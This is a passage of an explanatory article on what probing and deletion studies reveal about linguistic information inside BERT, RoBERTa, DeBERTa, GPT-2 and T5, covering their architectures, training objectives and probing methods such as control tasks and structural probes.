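# What internal analyses have found in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT and T5

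## The five model families and the evidence about them

BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT and T5 are families of language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting parts of it. Models in a family share an architecture and a training procedure, so BERT-base and BERT-large, which differ mainly in size, belong to the same family. OpenAI started the GPT series in 2018. Google released BERT later that year and T5 in 2019, Facebook published RoBERTa in 2019, and Microsoft published DeBERTa in 2020. All five families use the transformer architecture, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

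These models are old by the standards of 2026, and most of them are small. They still matter because anyone can download their weights (for GPT, only those of some models) and run the standard versions on one graphics card. Researchers could therefore train classifiers on the models' internal vectors, trace which words draw on information from which others, and switch parts off to see what stops working. Much of what we know about the inside of language models comes from this work. Judging whether a finding about BERT also holds for GPT-2 requires some knowledge of what the families have in common and how they differ.

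### One sentence through one layer

A tokenizer first cuts a text, such as *The bank raised its rates*, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. These five words are common enough to be one token each, but a rare word would be split into several. A look-up table then gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding, which in BERT-base is a list of 768 numbers. At this point the vector for *bank* is the same whether the text is about money or a river.

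The model then passes the five vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, and most of the research on these models studies hidden states in some way. Within each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

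Attention runs in several parallel units, the attention heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and the scores decide how much of each value flows to the first token. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

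softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key vector, 64 in BERT-base. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax to extremes where training nearly stalls.

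In an invented example, the query of *its* in one head scores 0 against *The*, 2 against *bank*, 0 against *raised*, 1 against itself and 1 against *rates*. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.07, 0.50, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.18. The head's output for *its* is then half the value vector of *bank* plus smaller shares of the others, so it includes some information about the bank, which owns the rates. BERT-base has twelve heads per layer, each with its own matrices and attention weights, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

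The feed-forward layer comes next. In the original transformer it computes

max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

for each token's vector x. The first matrix expands the vector, from 768 to 3,072 numbers in BERT-base; the function in the middle sets negative values to zero (BERT uses a smoother curve); the second matrix brings the vector back to 768. The same weights serve every position, and nothing passes between *bank* and *its* at this stage.

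Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

This running sum at each token position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their account of the transformer around it because a sum can be separated into its terms. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry. Since that step is linear, the score for any word splits into a contribution from the embedding, one from each head and one from each feed-forward layer. Researchers can then see which components raised the score of a given word.

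The model families differ in where they apply layer normalization, a step that rescales a vector to keep training stable, and this complicates comparisons between them. The original transformer and BERT rescale the running sum itself after every addition, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa inherit this. GPT-2 and T5 rescale only the copy that goes into attention or the feed-forward layer. Describing the residual stream as a simple running sum is therefore accurate for GPT-2 and T5, but less accurate for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

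### Which tokens may attend to which

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, so every token can attend to every other token. For example, the vector for *bank* can draw on *rates* from the first layer on.

In a decoder, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the example, *rates* gets zero weight when the model computes attention for *its*, and the remaining weights become about 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.22. The restriction affects *bank* more, since it can attend only to *The* and itself. Its hidden state is the same whether the sentence continues with *raised its rates* or *flooded in spring*, however many layers the decoder has. The hidden state at *bank* therefore contains less information about the word's sense in GPT-2 than in BERT,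 and an analysis of GPT-2 has to look for that sense at a later token.

T5 has an encoder and a decoder. Each token in the encoder can attend to the whole input. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier output tokens, as in GPT. The decoder also uses cross-attention, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, draws the three attention patterns as a square for the encoder, a triangle for the decoder and a rectangle for cross-attention. A study of attention in T5 therefore has to distinguish three kinds of attention weights, and a reference to "layer 6" has to specify the encoder or the decoder.

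These patterns have several names. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, use the terms fully visible and causal masking, and many authors call encoders "bidirectional" models and decoders "causal" models. The difference can be quite small in code. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT to compare the two, and describe the architectures as nearly identical apart from the masking.

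### Four pretraining objectives

The masking pattern limits what a model can usefully learn to predict. An encoder can't train on guessing the next word, because that word is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues solved this by hiding some of the words and training the model to predict them.

Their objective, masked language modelling, turns the example into *The bank (mask) its rates* and trains the model to predict *raised* from the words on both sides. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask token never appears when people later use the model, and a model that had learned to work only at mask tokens would be of little use on ordinary text. BERT was also trained on next sentence prediction,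 in which it received two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second actually followed the first, as it did in half the cases.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's masking task but drops its second task, next-sentence prediction. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that removing it left results on standard benchmarks equal or slightly better. RoBERTa also masks each sequence anew every time it is used in training. BERT's data preparation created ten masked versions of each sequence in advance, so each version was used four times over 40 passes through the data.

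Causal language modelling, GPT's objective, trains the model to predict each token from the tokens before it. In *The bank raised*, for example, the model predicts *bank* from *The*, then *raised* from *The bank*. It learns from a prediction at every position, compared with about one in seven under masked language modelling. The trained model can also generate text without further training, by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it to the input.

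T5 is trained with span corruption, which removes stretches of the input and replaces each with a numbered placeholder called a sentinel. If *raised its* is removed from *The bank raised its rates*, the encoder reads *The bank (sentinel 1) rates* and the decoder has to write *(sentinel 1) raised its (sentinel 2)*, where the last sentinel marks the end. Raffel and colleagues had the decoder write only the missing pieces because this takes less computation than writing out the whole text. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model with no other training, such as the revised version 1.1, has never been trained on input without sentinels or had to produce ordinary running text. A researcher who records its hidden states on a plain sentence is therefore observing it on a kind of input it did not train on. The original T5 checkpoints partly avoid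 this problem because Google mixed labelled tasks such as translation and question answering into their pretraining, but that makes it harder to tell what they learned from raw text alone.

The fourth objective, replaced-token detection, comes from ELECTRA and uses two networks. The smaller one, the generator, trains on masked language modelling and fills the gap with a plausible word, perhaps giving *The bank cut its rates*. The main network, the discriminator, then labels every token as original or replaced. Here *cut* is a replacement and the other four tokens are original. If the generator guesses the original word, *raised*, the correct label is "original". Like causal language modelling, this gives a training signal at every position. After training, people use the discriminator, which has learned to detect replaced words but not to predict missing ones.

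He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, moved DeBERTa from masked language modelling to this objective, so the name "DeBERTa" covers two models with different training. They also measured how the change affects token embeddings. In a variant where the generator and discriminator had separate embeddings, the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens from a tenth of the vocabulary averaged 0.45 in the generator and 0.02 in the discriminator. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) In the final version, the discriminator takes the generator's embeddings and learns a correction to them, which gave an average of 0.29. He and colleagues read higher similarity as a sign of semantic coherence, but this is doubtful because two tokens drawn at random are mostly unrelated in meaning, and a high average may only show that the embeddings all share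 a common direction. The gap between the generator and discriminator is still large for two networks that learned from the same text, although they also differed in depth.

### The families side by side

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so every family adds information about position, and the table lists which kind. An absolute encoding marks a token's place in the text, such as fourth, while a relative encoding marks how far apart two tokens are.

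| Family | Type | Objective | Layers and width | Training text | Special tokens | Position encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | encoder | masked language modelling, next sentence prediction | base 12, 768; large 24, 1,024 | 16 GB, books and Wikipedia | classification token at the start, separator, mask | absolute |
| RoBERTa | encoder | masked language modelling | as BERT | 160 GB, adding news, web pages and stories | start, end (also the separator), mask | absolute |
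| DeBERTa | encoder | masked language modelling | as BERT | 78 GB, books, Wikipedia, web pages and stories | as BERT | relative, with absolute added near the output |
| DeBERTa-v3 | encoder | replaced-token detection | as BERT | 160 GB | as BERT | relative |
| GPT-2 | decoder | causal language modelling | smallest 12, 768; largest 48, 1,600 | 40 GB, web pages | one end-of-text token | absolute |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | span corruption | base 12 + 12, 768; large 24 + 24, 1,024 | about 750 GB, web pages | sentinels, end-of-sequence token | relative |

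The small checkpoints all have stacks of 12 layers, and Wolfram Research lists a vector size of 768 for its default GPT-2, the same as the others. Researchers can therefore compare layer 6 of one model with layer 6 of another without much adjustment.

The models' training text differs greatly, and file sizes understate the difference because the models pass over their data a different number of times. Raffel and colleagues estimate that BERT processed about 137 billion tokens in training and RoBERTa about 2.2 trillion, sixteen times as many. *mT5* (2020) gives a figure of around 1 trillion for T5. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that DeBERTa processed about half as many training samples as RoBERTa.

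Some pairs of families make better comparisons than others. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture, so a difference between them has to come from the data, the length of training, the vocabulary or RoBERTa's lack of next-sentence prediction. DeBERTa differs from RoBERTa chiefly in keeping a token's content and position in separate vectors, but it was also trained on less text. BERT and GPT-2 differ in nearly every way, including their tokens. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, while RoBERTa and the first DeBERTa use GPT-2's method of splitting text, with about 50,000. DeBERTa-v3 has 128,000.

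"GPT" in this literature mostly means GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), withheld the full version for fear of misuse, and released the rest in stages over that year. It then released no more GPT weights until the GPT-OSS models of August 2025. Outsiders could query GPT-3 and the other models in between, but could not read their hidden states.

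The other model families also have successors. ModernBERT (2024) updates the BERT-style encoder, T5Gemma (2025) is an encoder-decoder that Google built from its Gemma decoders, and Ettin (2025) is a suite of matched encoders and decoders. Far fewer internal analyses exist for any of these models.

### Which models researchers have studied

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what transformers learn about syntax, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025. Of these, 59% study only bidirectional models, 28% only causal ones, and 13% both. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. The review excludes encoder-decoders, so it doesn't cover T5.

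*Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 160 papers that look inside models for linguistic knowledge. BERT and its single-language variants appear in 122 of them, RoBERTa in 39, GPT-2 in 13, DeBERTa in 4 and T5 in 2. A claim about the internals of DeBERTa or T5 may therefore rest on a single paper.

Both counts probably overstate BERT's share of interpretability research. López-Otal and colleagues searched for papers with the words "transformer" or "BERT", which biases their sample slightly toward BERT. More importantly, both reviews are about language structure, where research on BERT started earlier. In other areas, the success of decoders has led researchers to study how they work internally, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Their primer concentrates on decoders because they are so successful and popular.

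Computing demands and limited access explain part of the pattern. López-Otal and colleagues note that methods which need a model's internal values require too much computation as models grow, and are impossible to use where the weights are closed. The effects of size are also hard to separate from those of architecture. In the results that Graichen and colleagues gathered on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, all the models with over a billion parameters and over 30 billion training tokens are decoders.

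Software has had the same effect. Hugging Face Transformers, which most people use to load these models, returns the hidden states of every layer for all five families. It also returns attention weights if the user selects the plain "eager" attention code, since the faster routines do not keep them. BertViz draws attention weights as lines between tokens and handles encoders, decoders and T5's cross-attention, although its most detailed view, of single queries and keys, covers only BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. TransformerLens was first built around GPT-style decoders. Its second version gives access to nearly every intermediate value in them, but has narrower support for BERT and T5 and none for DeBERTa. nnsight works with any model written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework, including all five families, but the user has to know how each family's code names its parts.

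Training a probe, a small classifier on frozen hidden states, takes about the same effort for any family, while experiments that overwrite internal values have been easiest on GPT-2. This probably helps explain why the methods used differ between families. Graichen and colleagues found almost no studies of causal models that rely mainly on probing. They attribute this to timing, since most work on causal models dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing had fallen out of favour. Across their sample, 81% of methods are purely observational, meaning that the researcher measures the model without changing anything inside it. If findings on BERT and GPT-2 differ, the cause may be the method, and only studies that run the same test on both models can rule that out.

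## What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of a text from the hidden states of a larger model. To probe BERT for part of speech, for example, a researcher runs it over sentences in which linguists have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, saves each word's hidden state after layer 6, and trains the probe to predict the labels from these hidden states. BERT's weights don't change. If the probe then labels the words of new sentences correctly, part of speech is decodable from layer 6.

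A property is decodable from BERT's hidden states if a certain kind of classifier can recover it from them, but BERT may not use that property when it predicts a word. For example, the number of letters in a word is probably decodable from any hidden state that identifies the word, even if no later layer uses it.

### BERT and GPT under the same probe

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) is an early comparison between model families. It uses edge probing, which trains a probe to label one or two marked stretches of a sentence from their vectors. In *The bank raised its rates*, the probe might receive the vectors for *bank* and *raised* and have to output "subject", or receive those for *The bank* and *its* and have to predict whether they refer to the same thing. The probe receives no other vectors, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence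 only if the model has moved that information into the vectors it receives.

Tenney and colleagues tested four models: BERT, OpenAI's first GPT, and the older CoVe and ELMo, which are recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word. As a baseline, they trained the probe on each model's starting embeddings, which contain no context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100. For ELMo, GPT and BERT, the probe learned its own weighted mix of the layers for each task.

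| Task | BERT-base embeddings only | CoVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Dependency label, such as subject | 80.1 | 83.6 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Type of named entity | 90.9 | 90.3 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 75.4 | 80.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
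| Coreference | 74.9 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 91.4 |
| Coreference that takes reasoning (Winograd) | 54.3 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 61.4 |
| Relation, such as cause and effect | 57.4 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| Average, with two further semantic tests | 75.1 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

BERT-base beats GPT, a model of the same size, by about two points on average. Its lead is largest on coreference (3.9 points) and named entities (3.7). This fits the difference in masking, since GPT has to represent a name before it has read what follows, but the experiment can't establish the cause because the two models also differ in objective and training text. Tenney and colleagues tested the effect of training text by retraining GPT on the news text used to train ELMo, and its average rose by only 0.15 points.

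Most of BERT's probing score doesn't depend on context. The embeddings alone score 75.1, and the 12 layers add 11.2 points. The layers add 18.3 points on phrase types but almost nothing on the Winograd sentences, where even BERT-large's score of 61.4 has a margin of error of about six points. They add the most on relations, 24.6 points, but many of those examples contain a word that gives away the relation, such as *caused*.

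Tenney and colleagues also ran two baselines, on ELMo only, that achieved part of the gain without the full trained model. An ELMo with random weights above its embeddings achieved nearly 30% of the trained model's improvement. A probe given the embeddings of just one neighbouring word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the embeddings and the full model.

### From a good score to "the model knows"

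Such scores show that BERT has learned syntax only if four premises hold, and each is open to an objection.

1. *The score is high.* Whether 96.7 is high depends on the baseline. BERT's embeddings already give 88.4 for part of speech, because many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs.
2. *The information comes from the hidden states.* A probe is itself a learner. As long as the vectors identify the words, a large enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn the task on its own.
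3. *The probe has found the property itself.* It may have found something that goes along with the property. Grammatical subjects, for example, usually stand near their verbs, so a probe can find many subjects from word order.
4. *The model uses the property.* Ordinary probing can't test this, since the researcher changes nothing in the model's computation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe could have learned by itself. A control task keeps the sentences and the set of labels but gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, *bank* might always be labeled 17 and *raised* always 3. These labels have no linguistic content, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy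 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They worked with 45 part-of-speech tags and the first layer of ELMo, and compared a linear probe with one that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
probe with a hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but it also learned 92.8% of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units in training and was the usual way to limit a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, the larger probe did slightly better on the random labels (93.0) than on the real ones (92.3).

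Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer simply makes the word easier to identify. The same could happen in comparisons between model families. Tenney and colleagues also used a probe with a hidden layer on GPT and BERT and ran no control task, so part of the two-point difference might reflect how easily the probe could recognize words.

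Selectivity can also mislead, because a probe's good score on a control task can come partly from the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that hidden states contain nothing about the random labels. Each label depends only on the word, and hidden states contain information about which word they stand for.

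High selectivity is not conclusive either. Embeddings tend to place nouns near other nouns, so a linear probe can do far better on real tags than on random ones without using any context. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it takes high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

Researchers still use control tasks on current models, with changes to suit the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, to catch a shortcut that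 a control for word identity would have missed. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Description-length probing measures how much effort it takes to extract a property. Suppose two people both have the hidden states, and one has to send the other the part-of-speech labels in as few bits as possible. With 45 equally likely tags, each label takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. If both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and the probe gives the correct tag for the next word probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits instead.

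In an invented example, the sender transmits 100 labels without the probe, using 549 bits, and then uses the probe to encode another 900. If the probe gives every correct tag a probability of 0.9, these take 137 bits, for a total of 686. With another model's hidden states, the probability might be 0.6, and the total would be 1,212 bits. The correct tag is always the most probable in both cases, so accuracy is identical, but the property is much easier to extract from the first model. A probe that must memorize to reach a good score does badly on this measure, because many labels have to be sent without it before it predicts well. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that part-of-speech probes became more selective with less training data, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones.

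### The structural probe

Another way to keep a probe from learning the task is to allow it only one very specific kind of solution. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, did this for parse trees. A parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. The structural probe consists of a single matrix B, the same for all sentences. It maps the hidden states into a new space, where the squared distance between words i and j is

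(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B to minimize the absolute difference between these squared distances and the tree distances, summed over all pairs of words in each sentence and divided by the square of the sentence's length.

Take the sentence *Rates at banks rose*. *Rates* depends on *rose*, *at* depends on *Rates*, and *banks* depends on *at*, which gives these tree distances:

| | Rates | at | banks | rose |
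|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rates** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **at** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **banks** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **rose** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

*Banks* and *rose* are neighbours in the sentence but are the furthest apart in the tree. A perfect probe could place the words at these points:

Rates (0, 0, 0), rose (1, 0, 0), at (0, 1, 0), banks (0, 1, 1)

The squared distance between *banks* and *rose* is then 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, and between *Rates* and *rose* it is 1, matching the table. Each link is a step of length one at right angles to the others, so the squared lengths add up along the path. Ordinary distances wouldn't add up this way, and Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances consistently worked better.

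To score the probe, they join the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and count how many of the true links it contains. If the probe put *banks* and *rose* at 0.8 and *Rates* and *rose* at 1.2, the tree would attach *rose* to *banks* and get two of three links right. Joining every word to its neighbour would do equally well on this sentence, so the baselines matter here too. On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, the scores were:

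| Representation | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
| Each word joined to its neighbour | 48.9 |
| ELMo's embeddings after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained layer's results are the best evidence against the possibility that the probe simply learned to parse. The same probe, trained on the same sentences, scored 20 points lower on the untrained layer than on BERT-base, though an untrained BERT would have been a closer comparison. A companion probe, which fits the squared length of each vector to the word's depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence 88.0% of the time in BERT-base and 64.4% with the untrained layer. The distance probe's scores stopped improving once B mapped to 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with the 768 in BERT-base.

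The main source for the other families is *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025). They trained structural probes on 32 models, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v2, T5 and later decoders such as Llama 3 and Mistral, but not BERT. Most models score best in the first half of their layers. The three-billion-parameter T5 stands out because most of its layers score poorly, although its best still recovers over 70% of the links. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's starting embedding from its hidden state and took their trees from an automatic parser. Hewitt and Manning did neither, so the scores can't show whether RoBERTa or GPT-2 encodes trees better than BERT.

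A probe can have good average accuracy and still rely on a shortcut. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with sentences that varied one factor at a time. Accuracy fell steeply when words were further apart. In sentences such as *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, three words between subject and verb lowered the share of correct links by 0.4. Accuracy also fell for words deep in the syntax tree, and at depth 10 the probe did no better than raw distances between hidden states. The predictability of the words made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the probe just picks up familiar word combinations.

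The bias towards nearby words leads to clear errors. In *The mouse by the cat moves*, the probe tends to link *moves* to *cat* as well as to *mouse*, just as it might link *rose* to *banks* in *Rates at banks rose*. The problem is milder in BERT-large, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to its two-way attention.

When a probe fails to recover a sentence's syntax tree, the cause could be the model or the probe. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards such links. A model might also encode trees in a way that no single matrix can capture, so a failed probe doesn't show that the structure is missing.

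### Predicting hidden states from properties

Many properties correlate with syntax, including distance and word identity. To address this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual probe and use a linear regression, called an encoding probe, to predict the hidden states from a list of known properties. They fit it once with all the properties and again with one group left out. If the second fit explains less of the variation in the hidden states, the missing group contributed something that the others could not supply.

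This also puts different properties on the same scale, which ordinary probes can't do. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identifies the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, each at its best layer. But the hidden states are harder to reconstruct without the speech sounds than without the speaker, so a property can be easy to decode and still account for little of what a hidden state contains.

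Shen and colleagues reconstructed BERT-base's representation of each word from a static word vector, which is the same in every sentence, and a set of syntactic features. The reconstruction was worse with the word vectors alone, so syntax in BERT is more than a by-product of word identity. Results for RoBERTa and ModernBERT look similar.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The syntactic features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, and BERT adds position to its embeddings directly, so part of the "syntactic" contribution may just be position. The word vectors contribute more than syntax, but they also have more dimensions. In wav2vec2, cutting them from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of its original size. Shen and colleagues also advise against reading much into the ranking.

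### Deleting a property from BERT

None of these methods shows whether a model uses what a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT-base's last hidden state and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, erased the directions in the hidden states that the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

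Erasing any directions from a model's representations may lower its accuracy, so the experiment included a control that erased the same number of random directions. If the random erasure lowers accuracy as much as erasing the property does, there is no evidence that the model used the property. In the table, BERT sees the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict, and its accuracy before any erasure is 94%.

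| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions erased, of 768 | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
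| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest result is for part of speech. Deleting the 12 coarse tags lowers BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while the random deletion lowers it by fewer than five. When BERT has to predict a masked word, its accuracy falls from 57.0% to 33.3% without the tags and to 54.6% after random deletion. A probe finds the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but deleting this information improves BERT's accuracy very slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers and no longer need it at the end.

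Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from deletion (p = 0.871), but six data points can't establish much. The result for phrase boundaries alone is better evidence that a property can be easy to decode from a layer whose output doesn't depend on it.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but their evidence is weak. Their procedure erased 738 of the 768 directions in the hidden state, which left the model able to do almost nothing. When they gave the model the deleted labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too. For masked words, the procedure erased the entire hidden state, and the control, which erased random directions, did exactly as badly.

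Newer deletion methods do less damage to the other information in a model's representations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original deletion procedure with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, random deletion hurt performance more than the original procedure did, which by Elazar and colleagues' own test would mean there was no evidence that the model used the deleted information. This didn't happen with either of the newer methods. Activation patching avoids the problem because it replaces hidden states with ones from another input instead of erasing information.

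### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

Across their 32 models, Agarwal and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a structural probe could recover trees from a model and how well the model did on BLiMP, a grammar test that compares the probabilities a model gives to two nearly identical sentences. One might expect a relationship if models relied on those trees to make grammatical judgements. Models that scored ten points higher on the probe scored an average of 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.117), and probe scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores. Scores on a second probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on, had no relationship with BLiMP scores.

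Structural probe scores were significantly linked to performance in only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, anaphor agreement (for example, choosing *themselves* over *herself* after *many girls*). Even this link may not reflect syntax. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in a model that ignores context, and its scores correlated with performance on irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, some correlations are likely to appear by chance.

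They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets from BLiMP, checking whether the probe found the link that the judgement should depend on, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models, about what chance would give.

This is strong evidence against using structural probes to rank models by grammatical ability. It is weaker evidence that the models don't use syntactic structure. All 32 might use it and differ in BLiMP scores for other reasons, such as vocabulary or training data. The scoring also varies by family, with decoders scored on the ordinary probability of the sentence, and encoders and T5 on a substitute that masks one word at a time. Three of the models are ELECTRA discriminators, which never learned to predict missing words, so it is unclear what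 their scores mean. Agarwal and colleagues also changed nothing inside the models, so a deletion experiment might still find that they use syntactic structure.

These problems affect how much we can conclude from the success rate in the literature. Of the 147 probing studies of syntax that Graichen and colleagues examined, 85% report recovering syntactic information from the hidden states. Graichen and colleagues warn that publication bias may account for part of this, since positive results are more likely to be published. They also found that probing succeeds about equally often across areas of grammar, while the models' performance varies widely. On BLiMP, the typical model scores above 85% on agreement but below 75% on quantifiers and on what a pronoun can refer to.

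## Where linguistic information lies in the layers, and what fine-tuning moves

Researchers train a probe on every layer of a model to find where a property becomes easy to decode, and whether different models have it in the same place. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports the best-known result. It concluded that the processing steps of older language software appear in the same order in BERT's layers, from bottom to top. Such software often labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, and then identified names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked pronouns to what they refer to.

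### The pipeline claim

Tenney and colleagues froze BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and ran eight edge-probing tasks on it. They used two measures of depth.

Scalar mixing gives the probe a weighted sum of all the layers:

h = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

Here h₀ is a token's embedding, h₁ is its hidden state after layer 1, and so on. The weights s₀ to s₂₄ are positive and add up to one, and γ rescales the result. Training adjusts the weights along with the probe, separately for each task, so a large weight on layer 15 suggests that layer 15 is useful for that task. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

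centre of gravity = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + … + 24·s₂₄

Cumulative scoring trains a series of probes. One sees only the embeddings, the next sees the embeddings and layer 1, and the last sees everything. The gain from a layer, Δ, is how much the score rises when the probe can also use that layer. Averaging the layer numbers by gain gives the expected layer:

expected layer = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

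Take an invented model with four layers:

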